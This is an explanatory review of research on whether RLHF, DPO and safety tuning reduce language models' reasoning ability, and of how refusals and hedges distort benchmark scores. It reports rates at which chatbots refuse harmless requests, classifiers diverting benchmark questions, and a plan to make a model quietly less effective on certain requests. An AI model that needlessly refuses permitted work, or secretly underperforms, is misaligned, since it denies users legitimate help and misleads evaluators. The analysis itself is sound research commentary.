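At λ = 0 this is the SFT model, and at λ = 1 it is the model after DPO. Values above 1 exaggerate DPO's changes. If DPO doubles the odds of one token against another, λ = 0.5 raises those odds by a factor of about 1.4, and λ = 2 raises them by a factor of 4. In the formula for ideal RLHF, setting λ to 2 is roughly the same as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty.

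Zhu and colleagues tested two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on benchmarks including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions). To measure how well the preference training worked, they used Arena-Hard, in which another language model compares answers to difficult requests.

| Strength of DPO (λ) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 82.2 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
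| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.4 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 57.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 59.8 | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |

Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost 17 points from one end of the scale to the other. The DPO that Zhu and colleagues actually carried out accounts for 9.5 of those points, and exaggerating it accounts for the rest. Llama's score rose by 3.6 points at λ = 1 but ended 2.3 points below where it began. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a difference between two of Llama's scores is about 2 points if we treat the scores as independent. Chance could explain most of Llama's changes, but not most of Qwen's drop.

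Zhu and colleagues describe the decline in reasoning as slight, which is fair for MMLU but not for Qwen's mathematics. After the same training at the same strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points in mathematics and 1 point on MMLU, while Llama lost nothing on either. This counts against the overhead hypothesis, because a general burden should lower scores more evenly. Qwen may have lost more in mathematics because it was much better at it to begin with and had more to lose from training on general conversation. The preference training may also have changed how Qwen sets out its answers, causing the scoring program to miss some correct ones.

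The extra layer may also be responsible for Qwen's 9.5-point drop in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the whole Qwen network as well, and compared the versions on two-turn conversations. On a ten-point scale, the SFT model scored 7.0 on the second turn. Ordinary DPO raised this to 7.8, while DPO confined to the extra layer lowered it to 6.7. They published GSM8K scores only for the version with the extra layer, so ordinary DPO might not have caused the same drop in mathematics.

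High values of λ can lower mathematics scores even when the reward is for mathematics. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a version trained by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. The training raised scores from 80.2% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and from 30.0% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition. They then trained new copies to match exaggerated versions of this change. The AIME score was 41.3% at λ = 1.5 but 29.6% at λ = 10, slightly below the original model's score. So Qwen's decline at λ = 2 doesn't necessarily mean that human preferences are bad for mathematics, because exaggerating the effects of other training too much can also lower scores.

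### Does preference training improve reasoning?

If RLHF improves the performance of large models as well as their behaviour, the alignment tax is negative. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a large model without RLHF. Their programming results are the most persuasive evidence, because the models improved at a task that the workers had never judged.

InstructGPT improved on RTE, a test closer to logic, though its scores fell on some other tests. In RTE, the model reads a short passage and judges whether a conclusion follows from it. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 56% right, little better than guessing. The SFT model got 57% and the RLHF model 70%.

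RLHF may raise a model's score by improving how it responds to the question, without improving its reasoning. A base model may not treat a bare question as a request for a correct answer, but solved examples in the prompt make the task clear without changing the weights. If RLHF improved the reasoning itself, the RLHF model should keep its lead when every model gets solved examples.

On RTE, RLHF's lead over SFT nearly disappears when the prompt includes examples. The SFT model then scored 70% and the RLHF model 71%, so RLHF mainly enabled the model to do without examples what it could already do with them. GPT-3 still scored only 61% with examples, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why it trailed. The test has only 277 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points, but the 10-point difference between GPT-3 and the RLHF model is probably real.

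When the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, had to say whether a snippet of text was positive or negative, the effect of RLHF depended on whether the prompt included examples. RLHF raised the score from 59% to 82% without examples, but lowered it from 84% to 79% with them.

Bai and colleagues' averages also fit the objection, since after RLHF their large models scored higher when given only the question and about the same when also given solved examples. Bai and colleagues suggest that the programming gains came from a better general ability to follow instructions. This helps chatbot users, who rarely put solved examples before their questions, but it is weaker evidence that RLHF makes a model reason better. The scores with examples also make it hard to argue that RLHF damaged the reasoning of Anthropic's large models, since the base models did no better even with examples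 to help them.

### Model size, the KL penalty and data

Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger networks were less prone to catastrophic forgetting, and warn that studying only small models could mislead. They also note that they collected their preference data with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers workers compared were closer to what large models would have written. On Shenfeld and colleagues' account, a small model would have forgotten more because its outputs had to change more.

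In InstructGPT, by contrast, the larger models lost more. RLHF without pretraining text lowered DROP scores, measured with the question alone, by 3.0 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 7.6 for the 6-billion model and 14.5 for the 175-billion model. On SQuAD the losses were 6.6, 11.2 and 20.6 points. The larger models started from higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of those scores. So even if size helps, it isn't enough to prevent losses.

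The type of benchmark probably explains some of the disagreement. DROP and SQuAD require the model to write a short answer in the expected words, while most of Anthropic's tests are multiple-choice. But this can't explain all of it, because the results also differ on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test that both teams used. OpenAI's largest model lost almost 4 points on it, while Anthropic's large models gained. The teams also trained differently. Anthropic had no separate SFT stage like OpenAI's, and SFT accounts for most of the HellaSwag loss in OpenAI's largest model.

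The KL penalty did not protect benchmark scores well. OpenAI's team raised it to 100 times its usual strength in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but DROP and SQuAD scores still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. They had set the penalty to keep the model close to GPT-3 rather than to the SFT model, so damage from SFT doesn't explain the failure. Lin and colleagues tried three strengths and found that a stronger penalty helped somewhat, though much less than averaging the weights.

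A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in RLHF. About 46% of OpenAI's prompts, which came mostly from its customers, asked the model to generate text, such as a story. Under 3% asked it to answer a question from supplied information, which is what DROP and SQuAD test. The model can therefore drift on reading comprehension even if the penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour on stories.

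Zhu and colleagues' results show a related problem, since lowering λ has about the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Halving the strength of Qwen's preference training avoided about half of the loss in mathematics, but 40% of the gain on Arena-Hard was lost too. Doubling the strength lowered Qwen's mathematics score by another 7 points and raised its Arena-Hard score by only 5.

Other training settings can matter even more. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Zhu and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on Qwen with a learning rate ten times higher, the model's score on a general conversation test fell from 8.5 to 4.6 out of 10, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 47 to 10. A drop in scores after alignment can therefore be due to bad tuning rather than alignment itself.

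Mixing in pretraining text worked better than the penalty, presumably because it acts on the neglected tasks directly. With enough of this text, OpenAI's smallest model recovered its scores on SQuAD and DROP, though the amount that OpenAI settled on doubled the training time. Lin and colleagues mixed in four times as much pretraining text as preference data, which beat weight averaging in reading comprehension but not in translation or common sense. They suspect that some abilities hardly appeared in this text, which was only about 0.03% of the model's original pretraining data.

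Zhu and colleagues traced one loss to the preference data, UltraFeedback, which contains only single exchanges and so gave the model no practice at using an earlier turn. Their Qwen model solved a puzzle about which executive parks in which space, using clues about the colours of the cars. When they then asked it to list the colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and wrote about which car colours have been popular over the years. When they added "According to the above passage" to the request, it listed the five colours correctly. In a further run, they gave a Qwen model one more pass through the multi-turn chats before DPO. Its score on second turns was 7.2 before DPO and 7.4 after, and the loss returned only when they raised λ to 2.

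## Does safety training make reasoning models worse at reasoning?

Safety training can make reasoning models worse at reasoning, but the size of the loss varies. In the worst cases, a few minutes of safety tuning halved a model's reasoning scores, while in other experiments the model became much safer with almost no loss in reasoning. In these experiments, researchers test a finished reasoning model again after adding one stage of safety tuning, which separates the effect of safety tuning from the rest of post-training better than most comparisons of RLHF do.

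### The safety-tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary chatbot, Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times, which took ten to fifteen minutes on eight powerful graphics processors.

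They ran the experiment once with short refusals and once with long ones. The short refusals came from DirectRefusal, a dataset they built in which every refusal has the same one-line chain of thought: "I should not answer this question!" The long ones came from SafeChain, where the chains of thought are longer and differ from request to request. One of them covers why someone would want secret details of an FBI investigation and what harm could follow, then outlines a polite reply.

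The team tested each version on the 2024 AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They also asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and used another model to judge how many of the answers were harmful.

| Percentages | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
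| Reasoning model made from it | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After one-line refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After long refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on the one-line refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score by nearly half. The model then scored lower than the chatbot it came from, so it lost more than its reasoning training had added. Training on the long refusals lowered the score by only 7 points, but about half of the harmful answers remained.

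The damage from the one-line refusals is too large to be chance. The smaller loss is less certain. The AIME has 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means three fewer correct answers. The 7-point drop on GPQA's 198 questions is about 1.4 standard errors, and the drop on MATH-500 is about two. Since all three scores fell, some of the loss is probably real, but its size is unclear.

Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models of the same size. Training on the one-line refusals lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training on the long refusals lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making it any safer. The other model, which DeepSeek had distilled (trained to imitate a larger DeepSeek model), lost only 1 point after training on the long refusals, or two questions out of 198. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%.

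All of this safety tuning used SFT, not RLHF. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety tuning follows reasoning training, but said it might not appear with reinforcement learning. Their procedure was a simplified version of the one DeepSeek used for R1. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for the safety tuning and trained the model's reasoning at the same time.

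Every request in the training examples was also harmful, so the model saw no questions that deserve long thought. Training on a one-line thought a thousand times could teach it to think briefly about everything, and a reasoning model that stops thinking early will do badly at competition mathematics. In that case, the model would still be able to reason at length but would have learned not to. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the original chatbot had no training in long chains of thought and still scored higher on all three tests.

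### Does mismatched data cause the loss?

Huang and colleagues guessed that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's chains of thought already resembled its own, so learning them required less change. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples.

An overlapping team, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), tested this guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on the one-line refusals, and its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. They then had the original s1.1-7B rephrase each chain of thought and refusal in its own words, keeping the original text if a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. A fresh copy of the model trained on the rewritten examples scored 48.7%. It was nearly as safe as the model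 trained on the original refusals, responding safely to 96.3% of harmful requests compared with 99.5%.

Rewriting R1-ACT, a dataset whose chains of thought follow a fixed three-step pattern, also raised accuracy after training, from 21.1% to 42.3%. Rewriting STAR-1, which has fuller chains of thought based on written safety policies, raised it only from 40.7% to 44.1%. All these scores are still well below 57.8%.

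This fits the finding that models forget less when they train on their own outputs. But besides changing the style, rewriting replaces a thousand copies of one sentence with a thousand different passages, many of them probably longer, so it may also stop the examples from teaching the model to think less. Rewriting STAR-1, whose examples already contained varied reasoning, produced only a small gain, as we would expect if variety and length matter as well as style.

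Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, had a model write its own safety training examples. They told it that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then recorded its chain of thought and refusal. They also recorded its normal answers to harmless requests. A separate safety model removed anything unsafe, and the original model trained on the rest without seeing the instruction to refuse. Across seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, average reasoning accuracy fell by at most 1 point and rose by as much as 3.5 points. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful responses on one test fell from 38% to 10%, while reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

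They also swapped data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.5 points of reasoning accuracy when it trained on its own examples, but 22.6 points when it trained on examples that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had written by the same method. The DeepSeek model's weaker reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, because Qwen fell to about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's own 54%. The DeepSeek model also got worse at reasoning when it trained on examples from Qwen, the stronger reasoner. The swap is better evidence for the mismatch explanation than the rewriting experiment is, because both datasets contained reasoned refusals and ordinary answers.

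Still, training on mismatched data doesn't always harm reasoning. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable each dataset was to the model before training. A perplexity of 7 means the model is roughly as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on the model's own examples. Yet training on STAR-1 barely changed the model's reasoning accuracy, which was 64.9% before and 65.0% after.

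Another of their experiments bears on whether short refusals teach a model to think less. They removed the chains of thought from the refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless requests. Training on these examples lowered reasoning accuracy by about 3.5 points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and by 2 points in Qwen3-0.6B, compared with training on the full examples. These drops are in the expected direction but much smaller than the 31 points Huang and colleagues reported, perhaps because the models still practised reasoning at length on the harmless requests.

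### What do the lowest scores measure?

Some of the scores in Xie and colleagues' experiments are too low to be measurements of reasoning alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot they included for comparison, scored 19.2% on MATH-500 without any further training, while Huang and colleagues reported 65.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version. On GSM8K, which is much easier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.4%, while Zhu and colleagues' simple SFT model, made from the same base model, scored 82.2%. The most likely reason is that Xie and colleagues' scoring missed many correct answers. It could have done the same with the safety-tuned models, so a score of 10.2% on MATH-500 after the one-line refusals doesn't mean that the model could solve only a tenth of the problems.

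MMLU-Pro gives a clearer sign. Most of its questions have ten options, so guessing alone would score about 10%. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3%, so it must often have given no answer that the scorer could use. The problem started before any safety tuning, when s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on this test and the ordinary chatbot scored 57.4%, although s1.1-7B did much better on the other three tests.

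Some of the missing answers were probably refusals. Xie and colleagues found little overlap in wording between the safety-tuned models' responses to MATH-500 problems and the original model's. They attribute this to the tuned models repeatedly producing refusal phrases from their training data.

The limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering probably makes the loss from training on the one-line refusals look smaller than it is. The limit lowers scores most for models that think at length, which the original reasoning model does and a model trained on one-line thoughts may not, so it would lower the score before training more than the score after. The opposite could happen with a dataset like STAR-1 if it teaches the model to deliberate about safety before starting on the problem.

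Both teams also trained s1.1-32B on the one-line refusals, apparently with the same settings. GPQA scores fell from 58.6% to 35.4% in one study and from 60.1% to 35.4% in the other. On MATH-500, Huang and colleagues found a drop of 43 points, while Xie and colleagues found a drop of 18. The difference must come from chance in the training or from how the teams ran and scored the test. A large drop in scores after this training is therefore well established. The size of the drop in mathematics is still uncertain, as is how much of the overall drop reflects lost ability.

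### Milder fine-tuning

In these experiments, much of the damage to reasoning came with little extra safety. Training on ten of the one-line refusals raised s1.1-7B's share of safe responses from 38% to 89%, and training on a thousand raised it to 99.5%. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. Xie and colleagues think the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed only a little training to respond to them safely.

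A developer can also limit how far training can change the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a simple correction to them. If a layer has a 4,000-by-4,000 grid of weights, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 16 million separately. LoRA with a rank of 32 instead adds the product of a 4,000-by-32 grid and a 32-by-4,000 grid, which together contain 256,000 adjustable numbers.

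Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout. After training on the one-line refusals, five of the seven models lost less than 2 points of reasoning accuracy, if any, and one of those five gained 2 points. The other two lost 4 to 5 points. Their harmful responses to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, also fell the most, by 25 and 20 percentage points. LoRA may therefore do less harm to reasoning partly because it often trains the model less.

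Xie and colleagues' results with a compressed form of LoRA support this suspicion. Training on the original one-line refusals kept reasoning accuracy at 58% but did little to improve safety, leaving three of the four safety scores unchanged. After training on the rewritten refusals, the model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time, and its reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training.

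Ordinary fine-tuning can also do fairly little harm to reasoning if the data are balanced. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, fine-tuned all the weights of three reasoning models on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. They mainly studied whether a model resists manipulation better if it first practises on trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away.

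Safety tuning alone lowered average reasoning scores by 1.1, 1.7 and 0.9 points compared with the untouched models. Wang and colleagues report changes of +0.39, +0.06 and +0.41 points, but these figures compare safety-tuned models that had practised on trick questions with safety-tuned models that had not. In the two Qwen3 models, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by 8 and 6 points, while scores on MATH-500 rose by about 1.5. HumanEval has 164 problems and they trained each version once, so only the larger of the two drops is clearly bigger than chance alone would usually produce.

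They also scored the models from 0 to 5 on 1,000 trick questions that none of them had seen. These questions are close to the neutral, abstract tasks that the overhead hypothesis is about. Safety tuning lowered the scores of the two Qwen3 models from 3.63 to 3.41 and from 3.95 to 3.72, but raised the DeepSeek model's from 2.12 to 2.21. A small general burden could explain the two drops, but it should also have lowered the DeepSeek model's score, and it should not have improved performance in mathematics.

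### Reinforcement learning

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same safety prompts. It is the closest of these experiments to RLHF because the reward came from a model trained on preference comparisons. Responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long.

| Average of GPQA, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
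| Before safety tuning | 54.5 | 67.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 54.5 | 68.1 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 52.7 | 64.7 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 50.6 | 59.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 55.9 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning also made both models safer than any of the SFT datasets did. On AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse risky requests, the DeepSeek model's refusal rate rose from 26% to 66%. The only reasoning score that fell was Qwen3-8B's on GPQA, by 1.2 points, or about two questions.

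The averages also show that SFT does not always do harm, since training on STAR-1 lowered neither model's average. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. Yet Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on the same dataset, with a learning rate ten times higher and a much shorter limit on responses. STAR-1 also came from a DeepSeek model, so it suited the DeepSeek model here better than s1.1-7B, though Qwen3-8B did well without that advantage.

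Jia and colleagues suggest that SFT harms reasoning by making a model less willing to explore. They measured models' uncertainty about the next token after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model might change its approach. On AIME problems, this uncertainty averaged 3.12 in the original DeepSeek model, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1. But the lower uncertainty did not harm the SFT model's reasoning on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 46.9%, slightly more than the original's 46.3%.

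Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rewarding safe, correctly formatted responses. Its reasoning accuracy rose slightly, from 45.0% to 45.7%. But scores fell in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, to reward three DeepSeek models for safe responses. On an average of mathematics, programming and general knowledge tests, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.4 points with PPO and 3.8 with GRPO, while the smaller and larger models lost between 1 and 2 points.

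Sun and colleagues propose a formal definition of the safety tax:

*safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety tuning − reasoning score after)*

The score is the average on harmless reasoning problems, and an improvement counts as a tax of zero. This makes the tax easy to calculate but biases it upward. Suppose safety tuning has no effect, and the scores before and after it differ only by chance, with a standard error of 5 points for the difference. About half of experiments would show a tax and the rest would show zero, so the average tax would be about 2 points. The tax also includes any loss of score, so it is the same whether a model refuses to do algebra or can no longer do it.

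In SAVeR², a method from Sun and colleagues, the model practises mathematics and programming during safety tuning. This practice can hide a loss of reasoning ability caused by the safety examples, so for single training steps the researchers compare the full update with one that contains only the reasoning practice. They then apply the projection method described earlier, but keep any part of the safety step that helps reasoning.

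By their definition, the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters show no tax, and the 7-billion-parameter model's average score falls from 65.5 to 64.8. That model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, falls from 39.8% to 33.7%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 166 problems, and if the test was that size, the drop is only a little more than one standard error. They also trained DeepSeek's full R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. These results suggest that the method keeps the tax small, but they don't support the claim that it eliminates the tax.

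### Reasoning training also weakens safety

Reasoning training also makes models less safe, and this effect is at least as large as the safety tax. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% before any safety tuning. For the other two reasoning models, made from the same chatbot, the shares were 50.7% and 29.5%. Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 83% of harmful requests, while the reasoning model s1.1-7B responded safely to 38%.

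Part of this may come from thinking at length rather than from a change in the weights. Jia and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-8B, with and without a chain of thought. On prompts about deception, its safety score was 0.90 without the chain of thought and 0.71 with it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the final answers were safer than the full responses, so some of the harmful material was in the chain of thought.

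A loss of safety after reasoning training doesn't show that safety uses up anything reasoning needs, so it isn't necessarily the safety tax in reverse. Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-4B improved at both safety and reasoning, which would not be possible if a model had a fixed capacity to divide between them.

Forgetting explains both losses more simply, since the model gets no practice at refusing while it trains on reasoning examples and no practice at reasoning while it trains on refusals. Huang and colleagues did not run a control to test this. They could have fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless requests with identical one-line thoughts and short, helpful answers. If its reasoning scores fell as far as they did after training on the refusals, the cause would be the form of the examples and not their safety content.

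## Do refusals and caution pass for lost ability?

Refusals and caution can look like lost ability because most benchmarks give credit only for an answer that matches the key. A model that refuses a chemistry question, skips it or answers "B or possibly C" usually scores zero, as does a model that picks the wrong option, so this grading rewards guessing. Today's chatbots seldom refuse harmless requests, which limits how much of a drop in scores refusals can explain. But in 2026, safety filters diverted about 8% of one leading model's tasks in a major set of benchmarks.

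### Scoring a model that refuses

A safety-tuned model might refuse 80 questions on a 1,000-question test and get 690 of the other 920 right. Its raw score is 69.0%, and its score on the questions it answered is 75.0%. Its true ability could be anywhere from 69.0%, if it would have failed all 80 refused questions, to 77.0%, if it would have got them all right. The test can't show where in that range it falls, so if the model scored 74% before safety tuning, with no refusals, the 5-point drop in its raw score doesn't prove that it lost any ability.

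Part of the drop could even come from losing lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing would get about 20 of the 80 questions right, which would raise the raw score to 71.0%.

Using the 75.0% score on answered questions assumes the model would do as well on the questions it refused. Refusals may fall on harder questions, such as advanced virology. If the model could have answered only 16 of the 80 refused questions correctly, its true ability is 70.6%, which is 4.4 points below its score on answered questions. If it also scored 70.6% before safety tuning, the tuning left its ability unchanged, but the raw score fell by 1.6 points and the score on answered questions rose by 4.4.

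A fairer comparison scores both versions on the 920 questions that both answered. But it leaves out the other 80, which may be the ones the tuning made the model worse at answering. To find out, an experimenter has to get answers to them, either by wording the prompts differently or by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) shows how much results can depend on how missing answers are counted. Wang gave 16 chatbots tasks in subjects where they were weak and counted how often they went ahead alone and got the answer wrong. An outside system that took such tasks away from the models cut these failures by 72.9% when Wang left out missing answers, but by 55.5% when Wang counted them as wrong. In that part of the study, 28% of the answers were missing because of technical faults. Refusals create the same problem, and few studies report their results both ways.

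### GPT-4 and the horrible curtains

Hedged answers are harder to count than refusals, because a hedge can look like a failure to understand the question. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) investigated such a case in GPT-4. They collected the main results in April 2023, so the study describes an early chatbot.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. One test uses stories about a faux pas, a remark that offends by accident. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no.

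GPT-4 got about 60% on this test, while people got about 90%. It matched or beat people on all the other tests in the study, which covered false beliefs, irony, hints, and stories about misunderstandings and deception. It also recognised that Jill would feel hurt. Its usual mistake was to reply that the story didn't make clear whether Lisa knew. Across GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know.

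Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate the right explanation but rank it no higher than the others, or it might rank it highest and still not commit to it. To find out which, they asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, though it failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

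A model that always assumed ignorance would also have got a perfect score on the new question. So Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that they didn't, or was neutral. GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did. Its responses expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 cases when the remark was neutral, but in only 6 of 90 when it suggested ignorance. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could make the inference and that the original question didn't elicit it.

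Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chatbot, had the opposite problem. Its largest version outscored people on the original faux pas questions, getting almost all of them right. But it did not distinguish the neutral stories from those in which the speaker seemed to know, so its high score probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know. Meta had also trained this model with RLHF, so RLHF doesn't always make a model hedge.

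The study gives weaker evidence about why GPT-4 hedged. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's measures against made-up facts made it cautious, but they had no base model or earlier copy of GPT-4 to compare it with. The hedge may not have been a mistake either, because the story leaves out what Lisa knew, and a careful reader could reasonably point that out.

Later studies have not settled how far the result still applies. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 a longer version of the test in November 2023 (*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, 2026). They told it to choose the single most likely answer and recorded hedges separately from correctness. GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, close to the 95% adults scored in earlier research. It still used words such as "maybe" in 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones. GPT-3.5 hedged less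 and gave more wrong answers.

The rise from 60% to 92% doesn't prove that the instruction to choose removed the problem, because too much else changed. The 92% is an average over six questions per story, some of them easier than the one about the speaker's knowledge. Holl-Etten and colleagues also used a later version of the model and didn't run the test without their instruction. More lenient scoring is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise, since Strachan and colleagues had tried giving credit for uncertain answers and GPT-4's results hardly improved. If a reply is only that the matter is unclear, it contains no correct answer to credit.

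On a different set of faux pas questions, *UniToMBench* (2025) reports a score of 64.8% for the newer GPT-4o. Prompting the model to consider each character's perspective raised this to 70.7%, but lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini's score from 73.8% to 65%. These scores don't show how many of the errors were hedges. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that recent reasoning models cope better with reworded theory-of-mind problems, but it did not test faux pas. None of the three studies asked a current model the "more likely" question.

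### How often do chatbots refuse harmless questions?

XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual tests of needless refusal. They consist largely of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Because the questions are meant to provoke refusals, a high refusal rate on them doesn't mean a model will refuse to do algebra.

Developers also measure how often their models refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of them and Opus 4 refused 0.05%. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* (2025) gives a rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5. These refusals were mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Even at 0.23%, a model would refuse only two or three questions in a thousand, which is far too few to explain a loss of several points.

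The rate can be higher in particular subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.6 in programming tests related to cybersecurity. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found a much larger effect in Claude Fable 5, where safety measures diverted about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most were science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

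This is the same proportion as the 80 refusals in 1,000 above, and it left evaluators with the same choice. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that a diverted question got an outright refusal when sent directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface. The evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 answer. Counting refusals as failures understates what Fable 5 can do, while letting Opus answer gives a combined score for two models.

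But these refusals are not evidence that safety training harmed Fable 5. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that separate programs, called classifiers, detect risky requests and stop the main model from responding. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the company's system card, reports very low rates of needless refusal on topics covered by Anthropic's usage policy. These low rates are compatible with the refusals if the classifiers are much more cautious than the model.

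The diverted questions were also probably not neutral in the sense the overhead hypothesis requires, since the classifiers look for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A puzzle about glims and vashes should not trigger them. Models do sometimes refuse neutral tasks, as they probably did with the mathematics problems in Xie and colleagues' experiments. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) gave chatbots reasoning problems from psychology and had to count refusals and missing answers separately from wrong ones. But that study used older chatbots, and Xie and colleagues' models had just been trained on refusals, so neither study is a good guide to current commercial chatbots.

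An evaluator can correct for refusals only if they are visible. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in 2026 that Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective on some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. After protests, Anthropic agreed to make these interventions visible. Under the original plan, an evaluator would have seen only poor answers, indistinguishable from those of a less able model.

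### The skipped puzzles

An informal experiment posted on an internet forum seems to show a more general caution. The experimenter gave several chatbots 20 very hard mathematics puzzles, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The chatbots attempted every puzzle when they had no option to skip. When they could skip up to ten for zero points, they typically skipped two or three, while a base version of Llama skipped none.

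Under these rules, a model never raises its expected score by skipping a puzzle. A skip earns zero points, while an attempt earns *p* points on average, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. But skipping loses little when *p* is small. A model with a 5% chance on each of three puzzles loses 0.15 points on average by skipping them.

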